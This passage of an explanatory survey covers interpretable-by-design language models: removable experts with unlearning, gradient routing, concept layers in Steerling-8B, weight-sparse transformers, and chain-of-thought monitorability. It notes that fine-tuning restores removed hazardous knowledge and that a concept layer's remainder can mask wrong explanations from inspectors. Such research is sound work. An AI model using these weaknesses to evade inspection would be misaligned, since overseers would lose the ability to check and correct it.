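|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone, no new experts | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU alone, then ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
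| As above, but with the new experts put back during fine-tuning and then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deletion alone left much of the knowledge in place, because attention and other shared parts also held some of it. But the new experts held a great deal, and putting them back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The five-point loss on MMLU was mostly in biology and health, so the dangerous knowledge was not fully separated from useful knowledge.

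The last two rows matter most for safety. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, but only a developer who still has the deleted experts can fine-tune in that way. The row above it applies to someone who downloads the public model. There, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with the life-science material removed, brought the score back to 63.0%. That is better than RMU alone but far from permanent removal. *Safin-1.5* (2026) already uses the method in a broader design for safer models.

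### What keeps the boundaries in place

The modules of Andreas and colleagues followed human categories, but only the loss on the final answer kept them to those categories, and it was equally low when the "count" module did what "find" was meant to do. In a mixture of experts, the program enforces the division by running only the experts that the router selects. This holds whatever the weights are, much as an equivariant layer has its symmetry before any training. Developers also have a reason to keep the division, since it saves computation. But the program doesn't enforce what each expert represents, so the experts match subjects that people recognize only as far as this helps prediction or happens to suit the router.

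Gradient routing divides a network by a human category and enforces the division through the rule for updating weights. In Shilov and colleagues' design, text labelled as biology cannot change the protected weights, even if changing them would lower the loss. This makes the division more robust than merely naming a module after a category, and the results up to 5 billion parameters are consistent with this. However, the protection covers only labelled text and depends on absorption for the rest. It also ends when someone else continues the training. Removable experts serve both safety and efficiency, because they use a division that developers already want for efficiency, but removing an expert leaves the knowledge in the shared layers.

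Gradient routing also succeeds partly because it constrains the network less than earlier designs did. It controls where a subject is stored but not how the network represents it. The units in the biology module are therefore no easier to interpret than those anywhere else in the model.

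## Language models with a layer of named concepts

Unlike gradient routing, a concept layer is meant to make individual units readable. Each unit in the layer has a human-readable name, and every prediction passes through these units. Researchers first tried this in classifiers with short lists of concepts. In 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. Its developers say the layer reduces performance only slightly and that this loss does not grow with scale. If they are right, Steerling-8B has avoided the scaling problems of most earlier structured designs.

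### From input to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two functions. The first, g, turns an input x into a score for each named concept. The second, f, predicts the answer from those scores and receives nothing else:

ŷ = f(g(x))

In one of their examples, g examines a knee X-ray and scores concepts such as "bone spurs", and f uses the scores to estimate how severe the arthritis is. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers, so there are two losses:

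total loss = answer loss + λ · concept loss

The constant λ sets how much weight the concepts get. In *joint* training, the program minimises both losses together. Koh and colleagues also tried *sequential* training, in which g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, and *independent* training, in which f learns from the true concept labels. All three versions did about as well on the final task as ordinary networks. They also let a person intervene. For example, a doctor who sees bone spurs that g has missed can correct that score and let f recompute the answer.

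### Why data alone cannot name the units

Concept labels are expensive, so it would be convenient if a network could find the concepts by itself. Suppose that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, determine every picture, and that one representation gives each factor its own unit. Francesco Locatello and several colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that infinitely many other representations fit the pictures equally well, even though every unit in them depends on every factor. A learner that has only the pictures therefore cannot tell which representation separates the factors.

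The idea of the proof is a rotation. Let z₁ be size and z₂ brightness, both following the same bell curve centred on zero, and define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

On a graph of z₁ against z₂, the data form a round cloud. The formulas rotate the cloud by 45°, which leaves its shape unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program can draw exactly the same pictures from u₁ and u₂ by first reversing the rotation. Nothing in the data favours "size" and "brightness" over the two mixtures, and any other angle would work too. If the factors do not follow bell curves, the proof stretches each one to fit a bell curve, rotates, and then reverses the stretching.

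An inductive bias can still favour one solution. The eight language models that encoded numbers with the same waves had similar designs and training, which may have given them a common bias. But even if a bias leads networks to the same representation, someone has to supply labels or check the units afterwards to match that representation to human vocabulary.

### Why labelled units leak

Labels specify what a unit should detect, but the unit can still carry other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues examined this problem, known as *leakage*, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021).

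Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally common birds that differ only in their tails, and its concept list includes wings but not tails. The "wings" unit should give a probability near 1 for both. If it gives 0.97 for one species and 0.93 for the other, it is still right about wings, but f can use the difference to identify the species. The average concept loss is then about 0.05, compared with 0.01 if the unit always gave 0.99, while the answer loss can fall from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to almost zero. Joint training will therefore push the model toward this arrangement unless λ is above about 17. Values closer together, such as 0.9999 and 0.999, can leak the same information with an even smaller increase in concept loss.

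Leakage also undermines interventions. A person who sets "wings" to exactly 1 erases the hidden signal about the species, so the answer may get worse even though the correction was right. A unit can also have the opposite fault and not depend on the thing it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used standard interpretability tools to trace concept units back to the input and found that the units did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. The paper questioned joint training in particular.

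Independent training is one remedy, since f never trains on the extra decimals. But it does not fix an incomplete list, and without a concept for tails f cannot tell the two birds apart. Many designers therefore add a *side channel*, which *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes as extra information that bypasses the named concepts. This removes the need for leakage, but nobody can read the information in the side channel.

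Designers have tried to limit this route. The method in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches the side channel off at random during training, so that the network learns to use named concepts where it can. In tests, the channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts could not predict. But when a person corrects a concept, the side channel keeps its old value and may still push the prediction toward the old answer. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) address this by learning how concepts and side-channel values vary together. Correcting a concept then also updates the side-channel values, though these remain unreadable. For example, if a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a side-channel value, raising the concept by 2 raises that value by 1. They report better predictions than competing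 methods, with interventions that still work.

### Thirty-three thousand machine-made labels

Guide Labs announced the model in *Steerling-8B* in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues published the technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, later that year. They work at Guide Labs and have a commercial interest in the approach.

No existing list of concepts was large enough to label a trillion tokens, so the team built one by machine. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, attached about 500 million free-form tags to 44 million short passages. A clustering program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, the language model named the groups, and the team removed incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. With some additional categories, this gave 33,732 labels. A smaller model then learned to assign them and labelled all 11 billion passages in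 the training set.

Most of the labels are topics, ranging from broad ones like "sports" to specific ones like "Mediterranean cuisine". About 80 describe tone, and only eight are relevant to alignment. An inspector therefore has far fewer labels for checking whether the model is misleading a user than for checking whether it is discussing mathematics.

The labels are usable but noisy. The final labels averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a concept is only tangentially related to the passage and 3 means it is moderately present. The language model that wrote the original tags also gave these ratings, although human ratings on small samples in earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher. Madsen and colleagues also showed people lists of words typical of a concept without its name. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they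 judged that the words did not. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well various names fitted the words. The machine's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit their word lists, but Madsen and colleagues did not test whether units in Steerling-8B respond to the things their names describe.

### How the model splits a score

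Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Otherwise it is a transformer with 32 layers. The last layer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each position, and an ordinary model would multiply h by an output matrix to get a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

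h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts. A small network assigns each one a probability kᵢ, multiplies it by that concept's own learned vector Kᵢ, and adds up the results. The second part, û, is built in the same way from 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and which the model forms during training. The remainder ε is whatever is left of h. Because the output step only multiplies and adds, the score for a token y splits in the same way:

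score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the output vector for that token. In a made-up case, "ballot" might have a score of 9, with 5 from known concepts such as "state elections", 3 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position, so the list is short enough to inspect.

Several extra losses give the parts their roles. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. Because a label applies to a whole passage, the program combines the probabilities kₜ of its masked tokens into

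1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give the passage 0.93, so one clear mention is enough for a high score. A second loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, and a third penalises correlation between the two groups. That penalty detects only linear relationships, so the groups can still share information in other ways. The training program also sets random parts of the remainder to zero to discourage the model from relying on it.

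To limit leakage, the program replaces the predicted known concepts with the true labels, always at first and later half the time. During a replacement, the language-modelling loss cannot train the known concepts to carry hidden information. The replacements are phased out late in training because no labels will be available when people use the model. None of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report directly tests whether named units carry extra information.

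### An exact split that need not explain

The split is exact because ε is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h, whatever the other two contain. Madsen and colleagues emphasise this exactness and say that tools applied to a finished model can only approximate what it does. But subtracting any mixture of 33,000 random vectors from h and calling the rest a remainder would give an equally exact split.

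The layer passes h on unchanged when the remainder is included, according to the appendix to the technical report. If the known part represented a passage about elections as one about cooking, the remainder would cancel the error and the model would write the same word. Nobody could tell from the output that the explanation was wrong. In a true concept bottleneck, such a mistake would affect the answer.

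After the release, the LessWrong commenter simulus raised a related worry in *simulus shortform* that training units to match labels might make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The worry is partly justified. The concepts have some effect on training, because the model sometimes has to predict with parts of the remainder missing. Removing one concept's vector while holding the rest fixed changes the scores by exactly the predicted amount, but the same would be true of a random vector.

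How much the concepts explain therefore has to be measured. The main measure, *concept contribution*, adds up the absolute sizes of all the parts' contributions to a score and computes the share that does not come from the remainder. Steerling-8B scored 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 afterwards. But this share includes the unknown concepts, so it does not show how much the named concepts contribute. It can also be high when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the known concepts add 3, the unknown ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 6/7, or 0.86, although the final score equals the remainder alone.

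The unknown concepts have the problem that Locatello and colleagues identified. Without labels, the data do not determine what each concept stands for, although the training losses and the limit of 128 may favour some solutions. Researchers have to work out the meanings after training, much as they do with ordinary networks.

The low concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. In tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. By a rough calculation, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The remaining measure of meaning is more informative. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that its vector makes most likely, and the average rating was 3.77 out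 of 5. The vectors therefore mostly favour suitable words, but this does not show that the concepts switch on at the right times.

### The layers below

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers, which can compute in any way that training favours. The concept layer describes the state from which the model chooses its words, and by then the model may already have done most of its reasoning or planning. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. Researchers who force most weights to zero, by contrast, are trying to make the layers themselves readable.

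Their steering experiments suggest that the earlier layers did not represent concepts in quite the same way as the concept layer. To steer the model towards a concept, they added its vector to the hidden states at several layers. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on quality. After the main training run, steered text scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, no matter how strongly they steered the model.

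The developers attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training, so they trained it to respond to them in four short phases of about 400 million tokens each. By the end of this later training, which also changed the data and several other settings, the scores had risen to 1.25 and 1.06. Named directions in the last layer can thus become useful controls, but they did not automatically control the layers before it.

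Outside researchers have also used the model's explanations. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examines an experiment in which examples written in a practical, action-oriented style made Steerling-8B more overconfident. The concepts whose contributions changed most included "Enhancing procedural operations", "Effective information exchange strategies" and "Sentence construction strategies". These may describe the new style correctly, but they do little to explain why the model became overconfident. The study did not test whether the explanations were right.

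### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the layer hurts performance by training four families of models. Two were *autoregressive*, meaning that they predict the next token, and two were diffusion models. One family of each kind had the concept layer. They trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. In the technical report, they describe the range of budgets as three orders of magnitude, but the listed budgets run from 6×10^18 to 3.1×10^20 operations, a factor of about 50.

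The table gives the fitted values with 90% intervals. The loss exponents describe the total loss, including the floor, so they are not directly comparable with γ in the scaling law given earlier. The size exponent measures how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Family | Loss exponent | Estimated floor | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) | 0.528 (0.503–0.551) |
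| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) | 0.621 (0.580–0.698) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) | 0.632 (0.541–0.707) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) | 0.686 or 0.503 |

The last entry has two values because the appendix gives one in its text and the other in a table.

The fitted slopes differ between models with and without concepts, and the intervals for the loss exponent do not overlap in either pair. Guide Labs' own summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), nevertheless describes "the same slope and a small constant gap". The technical report instead says that the layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount, but this does not produce a fixed offset in compute. For the diffusion models, the exponents differ by 0.019, so the ratio between the two losses changes by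 about 4.5% with every tenfold increase in compute.

The models with concepts improve faster with size and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones if the lines continued, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that they will. They attribute the steeper slopes to the concept list, which has the same length at every model size. The concept layer holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, 38% in the model with a 200-million-parameter transformer, 12% at 1.5 billion and 4% in Steerling-8B. By their formula, the layer nearly triples the compute per token in the smallest model but adds only about 3% at 8 billion.

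Small models with concepts therefore start with a heavy burden that gets relatively lighter as they grow, so their losses would fall faster with size even if the concepts didn't help. If forcing predictions through concepts did slightly more harm at each larger size, the shrinking burden might more than offset that harm and hide it within the range tested. The experiment is evidence against a large, fast-growing penalty, but it cannot show that the penalty is fixed. Shortening the concept list for smaller models would have made the comparison cleaner.

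The estimated floors, meaning the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, are no more reliable. If they were correct, adding the layer would lower the floor by about 0.7, even though both models in each pair predict the same text. The wide intervals suggest that the small runs do not determine the floor well.

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which was trained with about 250 times the compute of the largest of them. A curve with a floor predicted 2.61, a straight line on logarithmic axes predicted 2.25, and the measured loss was 2.72, so the steep slope did not continue. The curve's error of 0.11 is modest for such a long extrapolation, but loss falls slowly at this scale, and a rough calculation from the curve suggests the error is equivalent to about a threefold difference in compute. Even a better forecast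 would not have measured how much the layer hurts performance, because it only compares models with concepts to each other.

### Benchmarks and the missing twin

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, none newer than early 2025. It averages each model's scores on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
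|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, in line with the company's description of "within ∼10%". The closest match is LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice the compute and scored ten points higher. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six tests and five comparable models averaged 45.4.

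These gaps do not show how much the concept layer lowers performance either. Steerling-8B's training data contained little mathematics and code, and LLaDA's lead was largest on mathematics. The developers also masked too much of the text late in the main run, which lowered scores on the broad exam MMLU by about a quarter from their peak until later training reversed the drop. Steerling-8B might have done much better with the same layer and better training.

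Comparing Steerling-8B with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with the same recipe, but without the layer, would separate these causes. The technical report describes no such model. It compares models with and without concepts only up to about 10^20 training operations, less than 1/700 of what Steerling-8B used.

Madsen and colleagues also tested a stricter layer in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. They removed the remainder, so that every prediction had to come from known and unknown concepts. The loss was clearly higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which guessing scores 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The model could still use more than 100,000 unlabelled concepts, so a layer of named concepts alone would probably have done worse. The developers kept the remainder, partly because they did not know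 how this drop in performance would grow with scale. The small drop they report therefore applies to a layer that lets the whole hidden state through, and the effect of a real bottleneck on the performance of a large language model is still unknown.

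## Transformers with mostly zero weights

Steerling-8B has named units in only one late layer. Weight-sparse transformers instead have a limited number of connections in every layer, and training determines what their units represent. Designers of capsules and concept layers had to guess which parts or concepts matter, whereas weight sparsity relies only on the guess that people can follow a network more easily if it has few connections. This guess has mostly proved right in small models, but weight-sparse models take a very large amount of compute to train.

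### Why ordinary units are hard to read

A single unit in an ordinary language model often responds to many unrelated things. One proposed reason, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that networks represent more features than they have units, by storing each feature as a pattern across several units.

A network could represent three features with two units by storing A as the activations (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120° apart. To check for A, a later layer takes the scalar product of the activations with A's direction. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, and replacing negative values with zero removes the error. If A and B are both present, the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together, but the first unit responds to all three.

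Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026, *Sparse Transformer*) measured this mixing in a small language model. They trained a version in which only 8 of the 8,192 units in each feedforward layer could be active at once, and most of the units had a clear meaning. They then trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one and found that each ordinary unit combined about 150 sparse units.

The connections can be misleading too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs number about 331 million when written out separately, so they cannot all be set independently. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such *interference weights* are side effects of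 useful connections that share the same parameters. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, but a connection's size was a poor guide to whether it mattered.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this tangle from forming by training transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They started by keeping every weight and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point.

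Most of the models represented each position with a vector of 2,048 numbers, called *channels*. A unit in an ordinary model of this width takes input from all 2,048, while a unit in the sparsest models takes input from only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favours keeping it in one channel.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a group of nodes and the connections between them, that could still do it. A node is a unit, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel. Every node gets a switch. Switching it off freezes its activation at the average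 over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current text. The search minimises

task loss + k · (number of nodes switched on)

where k sets the price of each node. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the slope of a sigmoid. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same general loss. Performance on the task collapsed when the researchers switched off only the circuit.

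At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training lowered the general loss but usually made the circuits larger.

### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest circuit decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quote. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in three steps:

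1. At the opening quote, two units in the first feedforward layer respond. One is positive for both kinds of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value. Its query is practically constant, so it gives most of its weight to the position with the largest key, which is the opening quote.
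3. The head copies the value to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two units and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data.

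They explained three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel in an attention head detects opening brackets. The head gives every earlier token about the same weight, so its output is an average:

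depth signal ≈ opening brackets / tokens so far

A later head turns this signal into a yes-or-no answer by activating only when the signal is high enough. In a made-up example, a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 60 tokens gives only 0.03, so the model should misclassify it as flat.

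The complete model did make this mistake on long lists. It also made the opposite mistake when a comment containing unmatched opening brackets came before a flat list. Dense models of similar capability failed on long lists too. Correctly predicting such a specific error is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict it.

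The bracket circuit is less tidy than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 attention channels and units with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

### Circuits that the model does not use

A search for the smallest circuit can also find one that does the task differently from the complete model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on three tasks with English text. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but only some had smaller circuits on the third.

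Drori then invented a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" had to follow a sentence about a woman. No model had learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. The search can switch off so many nodes that it can apparently build a new mechanism from the rest.

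In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used a different method.

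Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The search also replaced activations with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. The bracket circuit predicted how the complete model behaves on new inputs, a test that these circuits failed. Gao and colleagues did not report such a test for most of their 20 tasks, so the 16-fold difference is weaker evidence of legibility than the bracket result.

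### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short Python function. To test a description f, they restored the weight only where f was true and calculated

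recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight active only where f is true. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. A good description applies to at most half of all positions and has a recovery of at least 0.75, while activating the weight only where f is false gives a recovery of at most 0.25. The table shows how many nonzero feedforward weights met these criteria reliably on ten new samples of text.

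| Model | Type | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's model of simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's model of simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Of the weights that most affected the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. One weight in the Python model had almost no effect except at the words "import" and "from". A unit that responded to numbers had nine input weights, several of which dealt with numbers of a particular length.

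Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Some may have a description that the method cannot express, because the functions test only nearby tokens and cannot check, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, an inspector can learn from a description when a weight matters but not what the weight computes.

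### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Matching a dense model trained with 10^25 operations would therefore take 10^27 to 10^28 operations. They do not show whether this multiple stays the same as models grow.

Multiplying by zero takes no work in principle, but current chips cannot take much advantage of this. Graphics processors get most of their speed from special circuits that multiply solid blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, nearly every block contains some, and the chip has to move and multiply all the zeros around them. The slower circuits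 can skip the zeros, and the researchers found them faster than the special circuits when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Training is also a problem, because choosing which weights to keep requires a gradient for every weight, including those that are currently zero, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion weights to update. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still lists this as an open problem.

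Better code can recover some of the lost efficiency, and Drori's version trained about three times faster. New chips would help too, but the hardware lottery is only part of the explanation. A chip designed for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any number to any arithmetic circuit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models cannot catch up in efficiency even on custom hardware and are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They suggest building interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger dense models contain similar circuits.

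### Bridges to dense models

They also propose using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside *bridges*, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder from the dense model to the sparse one and a decoder back.

Three additional losses keep the sparse model's computations matched to the dense model's. The first penalises inaccurate translations. The second runs the dense model up to some layer, translates its activations and runs the remaining layers of the sparse model on them, then penalises any difference from the dense model's normal output. The third does the same in the other direction. If training succeeds, a person can find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model.

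Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the model a string that began with a double quote and set the sparse channel for quote type to its single-quote value. After translation, this change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

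The experiment shows that two hand-picked channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but it does not show that the sparse and dense models compute their answers in the same way. Bridges also do not remove the extra compute needed to train sparse models, because a sparse model that could stand in for a whole frontier model would have to be about as capable. The researchers therefore suggest training bridged models only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception, but they have not yet shown that this works.

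### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Later researchers have tried to make trained models sparse instead of starting again. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A · B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and then retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model reached a loss of 3.44 with less than 1% as many training tokens as a model trained to be sparse from the start, which reached 3.45.

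However, both models kept about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, far more than OpenAI's one in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix. The method has produced savings at mild sparsity, but nobody has shown savings at the sparsity levels that gave the simplest circuits.

Korznikov and colleagues' model keeps its weights dense but limits how many units can be active at once. A separate language model described what activated each unit, then used the description to predict when the unit would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Restricting the number of active units raised the loss, but a wider layer could offset the increase. By their fitted formula, cutting the active units from 64 to 8 required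 a layer about 2.3 times as wide. The model had only five layers and was trained on children's stories, so this ratio may not hold for large models.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports better evidence at scale. Further training of models with up to seven billion parameters removed all but about 0.4% of the links through which one token attends to another, without raising the loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. But the components are whole attention heads and feedforward layers, which people still have to interpret.

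Ordinary units may also be more useful than the superposition hypothesis suggests. Researchers often use a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to translate a dense model's activations into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the original feedforward units describe a model's computations as sparsely as those features do. They used the units to trace circuits without retraining the model. If this works for complex behaviour, it weakens the case for using 100 times as much compute for a sparse model.

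## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

Designers have to build in concept layers and weight sparsity, which reduce performance or require more compute. Today's large language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a hard question. This text is also readable, but it makes the models more capable, and nobody designed it for inspectors. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak recalls that people once expected capable agents to reason entirely in vectors, which would have left overseers only their behaviour to judge. Korbak calls it luck that they came to reason in text instead.

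### Why long reasoning passes through text

An ordinary transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. This limits how many steps in a row the model can take before it has to write something. One task in which every step needs the previous result is to start with 14 and, nine times in a row, square the number, add 1 and keep the last three digits. The results are 197, 810, 101, 202, 805, 26, 677, 330 and 901.

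Suppose a model's layers can do three of these steps per token, and the model has memorised no shortcuts. It can't answer 901 straight away, but it can write 101. The first layer can then start from that number because it is part of the text, so the model can go on to write 26 and finally 901. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers. If the model has D layers and writes T tokens, its longest chain of successive operations grows from D layers to about D × T.

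Attention does not remove the limit. A layer can look up what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but the last layer's results reach the first layer only through the token the model wrote. A person who reads "101, 26, 901" therefore sees two of the eight intermediate results and can check them.

The limit forces models to do long reasoning through tokens, but those tokens could still mean something other than what they appear to mean. Models write their reasoning in ordinary language mostly because they learned from text that people wrote.

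### The case for preserving it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that readable reasoning offers a rare opportunity to monitor AI systems. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

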